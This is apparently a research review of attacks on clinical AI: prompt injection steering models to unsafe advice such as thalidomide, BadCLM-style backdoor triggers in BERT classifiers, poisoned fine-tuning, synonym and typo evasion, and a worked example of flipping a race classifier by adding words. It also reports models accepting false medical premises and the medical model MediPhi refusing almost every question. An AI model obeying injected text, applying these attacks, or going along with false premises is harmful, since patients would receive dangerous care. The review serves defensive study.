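Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases when it appeared in a discharge summary, but only about 8.9% when it came from Reddit. GPT-4o was again the most resistant, accepting 10.6% of false claims across all the material. Several models, including Google's small model Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. The medical model MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

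The *Lancet* commentary notes that the medically trained models did consistently worse than the general ones. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to do better, with exceptions.

The researchers attribute the gap between 46.1% and 8.9% to models being more likely to accept claims written in a clinical style, but part of it may be due to how familiar the claims were. The Reddit claims were myths already in circulation, so the models' training data may have included rebuttals of them, while the false recommendations in the discharge summaries were new. Putting the same claim into both kinds of text would better separate the effect of style from that of familiarity.

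The study did hold the claim constant in another comparison. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, each prompt appeared once in neutral wording and ten times with a logical fallacy attached, each time a different one. Most of the fallacies made the models more sceptical. Dennstädt reports that adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. Acceptance rose for two of the ten, an endorsement by an experienced senior clinician and a warning that ignoring the statement could have serious consequences. Both could easily appear in a real hospital note, where an appeal to popularity would be out of place.

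One possible explanation is that developers train these models by rewarding answers that help the user. *When helpfulness backfires* examines how too much weight on helpfulness can lead a model to go along with a false medical premise. A model that summarises a discharge note faithfully is doing what the user asked, even if the note contains bad advice. Whether it should also correct the advice depends on its job, since a billing tool can reasonably ignore it but a tool that writes instructions for the patient cannot.

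These experiments also cover only falsehoods that a competent clinician could catch, such as a test that does not exist or advice that makes no sense. If someone changed a potassium reading from one plausible value to another, neither a clinician nor a model could detect the change from that number alone. The *Lancet* commentary adds that the study used only text and did not measure patient outcomes or users' trust.

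### Instructions hidden in the text

A language model receives the hospital's instructions and the patient's note as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where the note begins and train the model to treat what follows as information, but the model learns this distinction imperfectly and sometimes follows instructions in the note. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing an instruction in the text the model will read. The attacker does not need access to the model, because a referral letter or a patient's message could carry the instruction into the record, and the hospital's software would later pass it to the model with the rest of the record.

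*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often injected text could change a model's medical advice. The study used simulated conversations with patients, not health records. In twelve scenarios, the injected text pushed the model towards an unsuitable treatment, such as an opioid for a headache. In the milder scenarios, the text made the suggestion fit the patient's story, and in the most dangerous ones it cited invented studies or guidelines.

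The main test used three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations. Without an attack, the models gave the same kind of unsafe advice in only 4 of 108. All six failed attacks were on Claude-3-haiku, three of them in a scenario where a pregnant woman asked for nausea treatment and the attacker wanted the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. The unsafe advice persisted two turns later in 75 of the 108 conversations.

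In October 2025 the researchers tested the leading models on the thalidomide scenario, using a refined attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four out of five. None recommended it without the attack. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models, but they show that the problem was not confined to small ones.

This second test assumed that malicious code in the user's browser altered the message on its way to the model. Such code could probably also alter the answer on the screen directly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the models are vulnerable than that hospitals are likely to be attacked this way.

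Unlike a poisoned chat, a poisoned record will also be read by other people and programs. Some experimental medical systems have several language models play different clinical roles and discuss a case, but this may not protect against altered text in the patient's record, because all the models may start from it. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) points out that in earlier attacks on such systems, the trouble began with one model or in the discussion, so the other models still had clean input and could disagree.

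### Errors planted in training

An attacker can also tamper with the model before the hospital uses it. *BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) planted a backdoor in four BERT-type classifiers that predict death in hospital from MIMIC-III notes. These models are task-specific rather than general-purpose, but they illustrate the method.

The researchers added a meaningless trigger string, such as "mn", to some of the training notes and gave those notes the label they wanted. To strengthen the link between trigger and label, they also altered the training of the model's attention heads, which determine how strongly each word piece influences the others. An extra term in the training objective pushed a randomly chosen set of heads to concentrate on the trigger whenever it appeared, while the remaining heads worked as usual.

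| Model | AUC on ordinary notes, no backdoor | AUC on ordinary notes, with backdoor | Notes with the trigger that got the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

A hospital that tested these models on ordinary notes would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. The BioRoBERTa model with a backdoor scored higher on such notes than the version without one.

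The attack on ClinicalBERT worked about 90% of the time, both in making the model predict death for patients who survived and in making it predict survival for patients who died. The first result is stronger evidence that the attack works, because a model like this seldom predicts death. Of the 3,107 hospital stays in the test set, 2,748 ended in survival, so a program that always predicted survival would be 88.4% accurate. The backdoored model whose trigger meant "alive" was 89.5% accurate on ordinary notes. It may well have missed many deaths without any trigger, so some of the attack's successes in that direction could be ordinary errors.

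The attacker in this experiment controlled the training process as well as the data. A hospital would be exposed to this attack if it downloaded a trained model from a source it had no good reason to trust. An attacker could also replace a nonsense trigger with wording that is common in notes about one group of patients.

Poisoning only the training data requires less control than BadCLM, because the attacker just has to get false text into the collection. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up only 0.001% of a language model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, and scores on standard language tests did not change. This effect is small compared with BadCLM's.

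### Changing what a general model recommends

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of corrupting a general-purpose model that reads patient notes. They either added a hidden instruction to each request or fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, with no hidden instruction at the time of use.

The researchers used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, 1,000 for fine-tuning and 200 for testing. GPT-4 first shortened the notes from an average of 4,042 word pieces to 696. The three aims of the attacks were to discourage COVID-19 vaccination, to add ibuprofen and warfarin to the patient's drugs, and to recommend unnecessary scans. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the risk of serious bleeding.

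The models included GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in versions from April and May 2024, and Llama-3.3 70B, which Meta released in December of that year. The percentages show how often each one made the recommendation:

| Model | Condition | Vaccine | Harmful drug pair | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Normal | 100% | 0.5% | 24.9% |
| | Hidden instruction | 4.0% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| | Poisoned fine-tuning | 2.5% | 77.1% | 85.1% |
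| GPT-4o | Normal | 88.1% | 1.0% | 29.9% |
| | Hidden instruction | 6.5% | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| | Poisoned fine-tuning | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Normal | 99.5% | 3.0% | 36.0% |
| | Hidden instruction | 2.5% | 86.0% | 95.5% |
| | Poisoned fine-tuning | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean answers did not have these effects, so the harm came from the content of the poisoned examples. After clean fine-tuning, for example, GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 99.5% of patients.

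The corrupted models also wrote plausible reasons for their advice, which makes the errors harder to spot than a wrong label. They recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would do far better, so the figure is probably only the share of malicious answers it caught.

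Ordinary tests of medical knowledge would not reliably reveal the tampering. Clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o answered three public sets of medical questions. The version that over-ordered scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three. The version that recommended the harmful drugs had the largest drop, 6.5 points on one set.

The hidden instruction had much less effect on PMC-Llama 13B, an older medical model, raising its rate of recommending the harmful drug pair only from 2.5% to 11.4%. The researchers attribute this to the model's poor grasp of instructions. Poisoned fine-tuning, which does not depend on following an instruction, raised the same rate to 74.1%. The effect of fine-tuning grew with the share of harmful examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when they made up about 75% of the data. A few harmful examples slipped into a large,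 clean dataset would probably have much less effect.

One of the paper's reviewers doubted that the hidden instructions amounted to an adversarial attack. Nature Communications published the exchange in a file under the manuscript's earlier title, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*. The reviewer argued that the researchers had just given the models conflicting instructions, and that anyone using the models as the experiment did would have seen the prompts. The researchers replied that many people use medical chatbots built by third parties, where users cannot see the developer's instructions. The reviewer accepted that such products could be at risk but still called the setting "somewhat artificial" and asked for a less alarming abstract.

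The objection is fair when applied to the hidden instructions. The patient's note stayed the same throughout, and the models did what whoever controlled the prompt told them to do. The experiment shows what a dishonest supplier could do with a medical chatbot, but it provides little evidence about what an altered note could do. The objection is weaker against the fine-tuning attack, because hospitals may well adopt models that somebody else has fine-tuned. However, the main results for that attack assume that the attacker wrote all the training answers.

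Published tests also lag behind the models in use. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* covers seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o. All seven were substantially vulnerable when their safeguards were tested with requests to write medical disinformation. The newest models that Omar's and Lee's groups name, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, date from 2025. Later models may do better, but Yang and colleagues found no steady improvement across generations. GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama-3.3 70B was easier to corrupt than the earlier Llama-2 models.

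## Who would alter a record, and could the change harm a patient?

In the experiments described so far, the attacker can already change a note, a prompt or a model's training data. In a hospital, an attacker would need a motive and a way to get that access. Money is an obvious motive, and many people have legitimate access to patients' records. It is much less clear whether anyone would use the methods researchers have tested, or whether a wrong prediction would harm a patient.

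### Billing incentives

In the United States, the codes in a patient's record help determine what an insurer pays. Upcoding means submitting inaccurate, expensive codes to inflate the payment. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* (2023) cites estimates that fraud accounted for 3% to 10% of American health spending in 2019, or roughly $100 billion to $400 billion. It also cites a survey of 26 papers on using machine learning to detect upcoding.

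Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argued that this contest between providers and insurers would lead to adversarial attacks. They expected insurers to require an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before paying, so anyone who could change its output undetected could redirect a great deal of money. They wrote that upcoding is arguably already a form of attack, because it often involves finding combinations of codes that raise the payment. A provider might do the same with text, choosing words that are each true but together produce an unusually high payment.

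Fraud of this kind would be hard to prove, because selective wording does not conflict with test results or the patient's account, as an invented diagnosis may. An attacker could also stick to borderline cases, where specialists disagree and a reviewer cannot show that the algorithm's answer is wrong. Weaknesses might also last for years, because hospitals are slow to replace software. Finlayson's group noted that in 2013 most hospitals still used a set of diagnosis codes published in 1978.

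In *Science* in March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues gave a real example of how providers shape claims. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Those codes are accurate, and the patient gets coverage. The article also describes a hypothetical doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid but expects the insurer's risk model to block the prescription. The doctor might add phrases to the record that guarantee approval.

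Insurers and drug companies, like providers, can have a motive to alter records. The 2018 paper describes an insurer that alters borderline eye images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery it has to cover, and a drug company that alters scans to make its treatment look effective.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that adversarial examples resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the article's recommendations might do more harm than good. This is reasonable in the opioid case, because the doctor's wording may prevent harm if the risk model is wrong about the patient. But the insurer would see the same wording from a doctor who overprescribes.

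The financial incentives are well documented, but the attacks are not. Finlayson's group experimented only on images, using classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. Invisible changes to the images reduced accuracy to zero with white-box access and to between 0.01% and 37.9% without such access. The group's examples with clinical text were hypothetical.

Ordinary fraud also requires no knowledge of machine learning. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a review of published cases, describes a clinic that coded a diagnosis of back pain for a patient who had received only a tetanus booster and denied having back pain. In another case, the provider billed a routine visit before a vasectomy at the highest of five levels, although the record supported at most the lowest. Someone who can get paid this way has little reason to use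 gradients to design an attack. That could change if insurers' software became good at catching crude fraud, an escalation that the *Science* article predicted.

### Who can write in a record

Clinicians have the most direct access because they write the notes, and their choice of one phrase over another would not seem odd. Coders usually work from finished notes, so they have more control over the codes than over the text.

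Patients can also influence the record, because they supply the history that the doctor writes down and may send portal messages that end up in it. A patient might play down heavy drinking, or exaggerate pain to be seen sooner, as patients could before such software existed. But patients will rarely know which model processes their words, and they are unlikely to see its score.

Software vendors can change the model without altering the notes. Yang and colleagues corrupted general-purpose models with hidden instructions and poisoned fine-tuning. They name drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might exploit such techniques.

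Many other employees handle the data that hospitals use to train models. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators. These people could insert false examples during their normal work without seeing the model's code. Abtahi's group concludes from earlier security studies that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, however large the dataset.

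In one scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, a group sends fake patients with scripted histories to real appointments. An AI scribe, which drafts notes from the conversation, writes the invented histories into the record, and hospitals later train other models on these histories. The researchers rate their confidence in this scenario as low and know of no precedent.

Intruders might also alter records. *Jekyll* (2021), a study of forged medical images, argues that poor security leaves hospitals open to attacks on the integrity of their data. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Health AI plans to write playbooks to help organisations defend themselves against powerful AI systems.

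An intruder who can edit a record could simply delete an allergy or change a dose, which would mislead doctors as well as software. The *Jekyll* attack similarly makes visible changes to an image that can fool both a medical professional and a model. A subtle edit that fools only the classifier is mainly useful when someone will read the note and the attacker needs them not to notice anything wrong.

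### What the published attacks take for granted

The attacks on text differ widely in what they demand of the attacker:

| Attack | Access needed | Queries to the model | What a reader of the text might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raja and Tuwani's typos | The model's gradients and the correct codes | One for every possible typo of each chosen word | Up to 30 misspellings |
| Fatehi and colleagues' keywords | The names of the classes | None, if the attacker guesses a good keyword | A stray word, repeated at the end |
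| TextFooler's synonyms | The model's confidence scores | At least one per word, then more for replacements | Odd or ungrammatical wording |
| BadCLM's hidden trigger | Control of the training | None once the model is in use | A meaningless string such as "mn" |
| Omar and colleagues' false details | The ability to write in the case description | One | A test or disease that does not exist |

Few people in a hospital have both the right to edit notes and access to a model's gradients. Confidence scores might be easier to get, but the attacker would then have to submit many versions of the same note. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that TextFooler needed an average of 77 queries for a single sentence from a film review. A more thorough search method succeeded slightly more often but needed about 3,200 queries.

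An attacker may be able to avoid these queries by testing changes on a substitute model. In their black-box tests, Finlayson's group designed the altered images on a separate model they had trained, and most of the images also fooled the target. Someone with access to MIMIC could likewise train a substitute billing classifier, though it would probably work less well if the hospital's model had learned from different notes.

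The experiments also send the altered text straight to the classifier, whereas in practice a colleague or a coder may read the note first. They would probably ignore a few typing errors, but "breast breast breast" at the end of a lung cancer report would look like a mistake, and they might delete it.

### Do altered notes keep their meaning?

Synonym attacks are supposed to go unnoticed by such a reader because the text keeps its meaning. Morris and colleagues tested this for TextFooler by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the altered text preserved the meaning of the original. The average rating was 3.28, below the 4 that meant "agree". In one film review, "riveting" became "baffling" and a "romantic ride" became a "sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, as many readers would have.

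People could also tell altered sentences from genuine ones with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers then made TextFooler stricter. They required replacements to be much closer in meaning to the original words and added a grammar checker. Readers now agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived, and their accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. But the attack seldom worked any more:

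| Text | Success of original TextFooler | Success of stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |

When the researchers removed only the requirement that each new word be close to the old one, the success rate on these texts rose again to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Most of TextFooler's success therefore came from using replacement words that were not really synonyms.

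Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 word swaps made by an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, and 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. For example, "recommend" can mean "commend" or "urge", but only "commend" fits a favourable film review.

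The automatic checks caught few of these errors. One common check, which compares numerical representations of the old and new sentences, gave sentences with antonyms almost the same similarity scores as sentences with true synonyms. Chiang and Lee also found that the grammar checker in the stricter TextFooler missed most wrong verb forms, so even its low success rates count some faulty sentences as successes.

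Both studies used general text, but the *Science* article unintentionally provides a medical example. A hypothetical model rates a patient as a high risk for opioid abuse when the note says "back pain and chronic alcohol abuse", but as a low risk when it says "lumbago and chronic alcohol dependence". The two phrases differ in meaning, although the article presents the change as an attack that requires no overt misrepresentation. Abuse and dependence are separate diagnoses with separate codes in ICD-10-CM, and lumbago is pain in the lower back only. A billing classifier would therefore be right to change its codes in response. The opioid model would still be wrong, because alcohol dependence is no reason to rate the patient as a lower risk.

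Whether an edit preserves the right answer depends on the question the classifier has to answer. Success rates for synonym attacks on clinical text are probably overstated unless clinicians have checked the edits. This criticism does not apply to most typos, which leave the word recognisable. It also matters less when a doctor chooses the words, because doctors know which terms are interchangeable.

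### How realistic are the tests of language models?

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tested how well language models cope with altered or misleading medical input. Two physicians judged whether each test resembled something a clinician might plausibly ask or write in routine work. They rated 11 studies plausible, 19 implausible and three mixed. Experts had been involved in 19 of the 33 studies, but only eight of those were plausible.

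Of the 19 implausible studies, 15 relied on what the reviewers call intentional misrepresentation, such as hidden instructions or a demand that the model defend an answer known to be wrong. These include the experiments by Omar's, Lee's and Yang's teams. Three used input that would not occur in a clinic, such as notes with key terms replaced by "[MASK]". The last one changed a basic patient trait, such as gender.

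These figures do not show that attacks are unlikely. The reviewers were asking about routine use, so they counted any deliberate attack as implausible by definition. A dishonest employee or supplier could enter text that an honest clinician would not. The review also left out tools that only summarise notes, including those used for billing, where the financial motive is strongest.

Chang and colleagues conclude that existing evidence is too weak to support decisions about using these models in clinical systems. They want researchers to run both adversarial tests and tests that resemble routine use.

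The two kinds of test are also less distinct than the categories suggest. The reviewers accept that false information can enter a record through a patient's faulty memory, a poor handover or incomplete documentation. A model that repeats an attacker's false detail might repeat an accidental one too. According to *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (2026), even a change in tone, urgency or the order of the facts may alter a model's recommendation. Hospitals would have to deal with these failures even without an attacker.

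### From a wrong prediction to a harmed patient

Suppose that someone alters the note about the 58-year-old woman with pneumonia, and the hospital uses one classifier to warn staff about patients at risk of dying and another to assign billing codes. Several things have to happen before she comes to harm:

| Step | Observed or assumed? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The risk model wrongly predicts that she will survive | Observed in the laboratory | BadCLM's trigger produced the attacker's chosen prediction about 90% of the time |
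| The hospital's software sends no alert | Assumed | The experiment ended with the prediction |
| A nurse gives her a lower priority because there was no alert | Assumed | Her fever and X-ray might still worry the nurse |
| She gets worse, and staff notice too late | Assumed | The researchers used old records, so no patient's care could change |
| The billing classifier assigns a wrong code | Observed in the laboratory | Raja and Tuwani's typos replaced correct codes with incorrect ones |
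| The wrong code stays in her record | Observed only in ordinary fraud | The patient with the tetanus booster had a false diagnosis of back pain |
| A doctor later relies on the code and treats her wrongly | Assumed | The fraud case does not show what happened to the patient's later care |

An attack success rate is therefore not a rate of harm. Suppose that 90% of altered notes change the prediction, that staff follow the wrong prediction in 30% of those cases, and that the mistake injures 10% of those patients. Then 2.7% of the altered notes (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1) would lead to an injury. The 30% and 10% are invented, because nobody has measured these rates for altered notes. Both would probably be higher where no clinician checks the model's answer, and lower where staff are already watching the patient closely.

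Research on current models also tends not to measure harm to patients. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study led by Mount Sinai in which 20 models made potentially harmful choices 16.6% of the time when they had no safety reminder. The study used prepared clinical instructions and did not measure injuries, treatment outcomes or how often such choices occur in a working hospital.

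If an insurer relies on a classifier to approve treatment, a wrong answer could delay or deny care even when the doctor has made the right diagnosis. Fraud can also injure patients directly. Finlayson's group cites a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary surgical procedures. That case involved no attack on an algorithm, but the group argues that if insurers used a classifier to check whether surgery was necessary, a doctor like this could alter the images and keep operating.

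### Documented incidents

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which someone altered a clinical note to fool a hospital's classifier or language model, let alone one that hurt a patient. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that no one had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. In 2026, Abtahi and colleagues described their scenarios as projections and "not documented incidents".

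Recent news on AI and hospital security has been about leaks of patient data. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) reports one such case from October. The same month, *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) described hospitals' concern that unauthorised AI agents could expose personal information.

The lack of known cases suggests that such attacks are rare, especially since ordinary upcoding is regularly discovered. But this evidence is weak, because a successful attack would be hard to recognise. Billing classifiers already make many mistakes, so a hospital that found a missing pneumonia code would probably assume it was an ordinary error. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoned training data would commonly go undetected for 6 to 12 months. Systems for reporting AI errors are also new. ECRI, an American patient-safety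 organisation, expanded its reporting network to cover them only in August 2026 (Taylor 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

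## Can software tell a patient's race or sex from redacted notes, and can that prediction be flipped?

Models can easily predict a patient's sex from clinical notes. Race is harder to predict, but models can often do it even after every explicit mention of race has been removed.

### How much the notes give away

Boag and colleagues tried to predict sex, age and ethnicity from the MIMIC-III notes of 29,979 intensive-care patients, and expected all three to be easy. Sex was easy to predict, with an AUC of 0.914 for a model that only checks which words occur. The result for age was less clear-cut. The same model sorted patients into three bands (under 50, 50 to 80, and over 80) with an average F1 of 0.635, even though the researchers had replaced each stated age with a marker for the decade. They attributed this to their limit of twenty words per note, which tended to leave out routine facts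 such as age.

Ethnicity was the hardest trait to predict. The AUC for distinguishing White patients from everyone else was 0.619, and two more complex models did worse, at 0.580 and 0.533. Boag's group pointed out that the notes rarely mention race. Since 71% of the patients were White, staff may have treated that as the default and not recorded it. When the notes did mention ethnicity, it was usually because of a language barrier, as in "Spanish-speaking".

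Four years later, Adam and colleagues got a much better result on a narrower question. They included only patients who described themselves as Black or White, because "non-White" lumps together very different people. They used 668,768 nursing notes on 28,032 patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC, and 3,554,802 notes on 29,807 patients from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. About 10% of the Boston patients and 20% of the New York patients were Black.

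To redact the notes, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the originals and read through the words it relied on most. They then deleted every word that named a race: "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". The New York notes still contained identifying details, so the researchers also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that could indicate race.

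Their best model, which combined two word-count classifiers, reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The AUC stayed above 0.7 in every subgroup they checked, including patients with diabetes, patients with obesity and newborns in intensive care. Adam's group attributes much of the improvement over 0.619 to the narrower question. But they also used all the words in the nursing notes instead of twenty per note, which probably helped.

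Deleting more words weakened the prediction but did not eliminate it. The AUC in Boston fell to 0.76 when the researchers removed common words about skin, and to 0.73 when they removed the 25 words that most strongly predicted each race.

Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, ran a similar test for sex on about 1,300 clinical documents. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. A BERT classifier scored 0.94 on the intact text. The researchers then deleted 20 gendered words, such as common pronouns, and trained the classifier on the remaining text. It scored −0.06, no better than guessing, after one pass through the training data, but 0.88 after ten passes. A test with too little training can therefore miss that redacted notes still reveal sex.

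Minot's group also tried a more thorough method on MIMIC-III. The group ranked words by how differently they appear in men's and women's notes, then deleted them from the top down. Removing the top 268 words cut the score from above 0.9 to about 0.2. To bring it down to the level of guessing, they had to remove the words behind nearly 80% of the difference between the two sets of notes, which left many documents drastically shorter. Most classifiers for common diagnoses lost little accuracy until about that point, but a weak classifier for urinary tract infections lost all its predictive power.

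More recent work suggests traces of race also survive summarising. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained a classifier to choose among five recorded racial categories from short summaries of a hospital stay in MIMIC-IV. The test set had equal numbers from each category, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 29.8% of the time on summaries written by clinicians and about 30% on summaries written by a language model. The signal is weak, and most individual predictions would be wrong.

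Explicit mentions of race probably explain only a small part of this accuracy. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found such mentions in only 4.3% of a set of MIMIC-III discharge summaries. At the same rate in Liu's summaries, a classifier that used those mentions and guessed the rest would be right about 23% of the time.

General-purpose language models can make such guesses without special training. *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024) describes a test in which three models had to name a patient's race from a conversation. GPT-4 did best and Llama-3 came second, both ahead of random guessing, while Claude-3 declined to speculate.

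Redacting the text would also leave information about race or ethnicity in the rest of the record. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn to predict race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, and *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that they can do so from scans.

### The words behind the prediction

In Adam and colleagues' experiment, "sickle", "asthma" and "hypertension" pointed to Black patients, who have higher rates of those conditions. Other words that indicated race reflected religion or language. In New York, "baptist" and "bible" pointed to Black patients, and "kosher" and "russian" to White ones.

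The words about skin are more worrying. "Reddened", "pale", "bruising" and "ecchymotic" (bruised) strongly predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Intensive-care patients often cannot move, and redness can be the first sign of a pressure injury. Nurses may be missing it on darker skin. The researchers say their analysis cannot establish this, because a difference in wording does not prove a difference in care.

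The notes also described Black and White patients differently. In Boston, 64% of married White women had a note that mentioned a husband, compared with 50% of married Black women. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. "Difficult" was more common in Black patients' notes in Boston, but some of that difference came from the phrase "difficult stick", which means that a patient's veins are hard to reach with a needle.

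Adam's group then asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients, five Black and five White, from redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and said that about three quarters of their answers were complete guesses. They identified 70% of the White patients but only 37% of the Black ones, probably because they tended to answer "White" when unsure. When they said they had some idea of the answer, they were right only 40% of the time.

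The researchers conclude that a doctor overseeing a clinical model would probably not notice if it were relying on race. That seems likely, but the experiment does not show that the model identifies race from notes better than physicians do. The researchers chose four notes that their model had classified correctly, four that it had misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain. The model would also have scored about 50% on those ten notes.

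### Unequal treatment without a race field

A model that can infer race does not necessarily use it. Adam and colleagues explored what might happen by combining real notes with an invented treatment. They used notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults in MIMIC and randomly labeled half of the patients as having a condition, such as acute pain, that called for treatment. They then assigned the treatment unfairly. In one version, 80% of eligible White patients received it, compared with 70% of eligible Black patients.

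Next they trained a model to predict who would be treated. They gave it the redacted notes and indicated which patients had the condition, but left out race. It still learned to recommend the treatment less often for Black patients. A 10-point gap in the training data produced a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10 points.

The gap shrank because the model could infer race only imperfectly. As a rough illustration, suppose it treated two thirds of each group as members of their own race and one third as members of the other. A 30-point gap would then become (2/3 − 1/3) × 30 = 10 points.

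The set-up made race unusually easy for a model to pick up, because the condition was random and the notes contained nothing else that could help predict who would be treated. Real notes also contain medical reasons for a treatment, and a model might rely on those instead. But those reasons may also be recorded differently for Black and White patients, as the words about skin were.

### Flipping the prediction

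The published word weights can be used to estimate how small an edit could change a predicted race. The classifier adds up its weights to get the log-odds that the patient is Black, *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability, so *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). Positive weights point to Black patients and negative ones to White patients.

Suppose a Boston patient's notes add up to *z* = +0.30, so *p* is 0.57 and the prediction is Black. The weight for "reddened" is −0.44. Adding that word once lowers *z* to 0.30 − 0.44 = −0.14, so the probability falls to 0.47 and the prediction changes to White. This illustration assumes the model uses raw word counts.

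A confident prediction would be harder to flip. At *z* = +2.00, where *p* is 0.88, the attacker would have to add "reddened" five times to lower the probability to 0.45. The classifier also pooled all of a patient's notes, about 24 per patient in Boston, so the other notes might already have supplied plenty of evidence.

"Reddened" is also a poor choice for an attacker who doesn't want to affect the patient's care, because a nurse who reads it may check for a pressure injury. Praise for the family is less risky. In Adam and colleagues' example about the family meeting, SciBERT, a BERT-type model trained on scientific papers, changed its prediction from Black to White after they added "Loving and caring, independent with cares".

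They report that this happened in several instances but give no success rate. They also do not report adding a neutral sentence of the same length for comparison, so it is unclear whether the praise changed the prediction, or whether "independent with cares" or the extra text would have done so alone.

Changing the prediction for one excerpt may not change the patient's label, because a whole stay was labeled Black if SciBERT associated even one of its notes with Black patients. An attacker could therefore change a White patient's label by altering a single note, but would have to alter every note associated with Black patients to change a Black patient's label to White.

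No published study appears to have systematically attacked a demographic classifier for health records, so these few examples are the only direct evidence. A proper test would report how often the attack works and how many words it changes, and would have clinicians check that the edited notes keep their meaning. There is little reason to expect race classifiers to resist such attacks well. SciBERT did no better than the other models that Moradi and Samwald attacked with typos and word swaps.

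### Hiding a trait on purpose

Researchers have also used this kind of evasion attack to help people on social media avoid being profiled. The method, called attribute obfuscation, changes a text so that a classifier can no longer infer a trait of the person concerned, such as gender or age.

In *Turning Attacks into Protection*, Li, Chen and Wu built a tool that does this for tweets and blog posts. Like TextFooler, it first finds the words that most affect the classifier's prediction. It then produces several altered versions of the text by replacing those words with near-synonyms or small misspellings, combines the most successful versions and repeats until the prediction changes. In one tweet, replacing "like" with "love" and "joker" with "jokor" changed the predicted sex of the author from male (53% confidence) to female (87% confidence).

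| Text and trait | Average length in words | Average words changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, gender | 14 | 1.7 | 62.25% | 15.64% |
| Blogs, gender | 36 | 3.2 | 69.20% | 8.21% |
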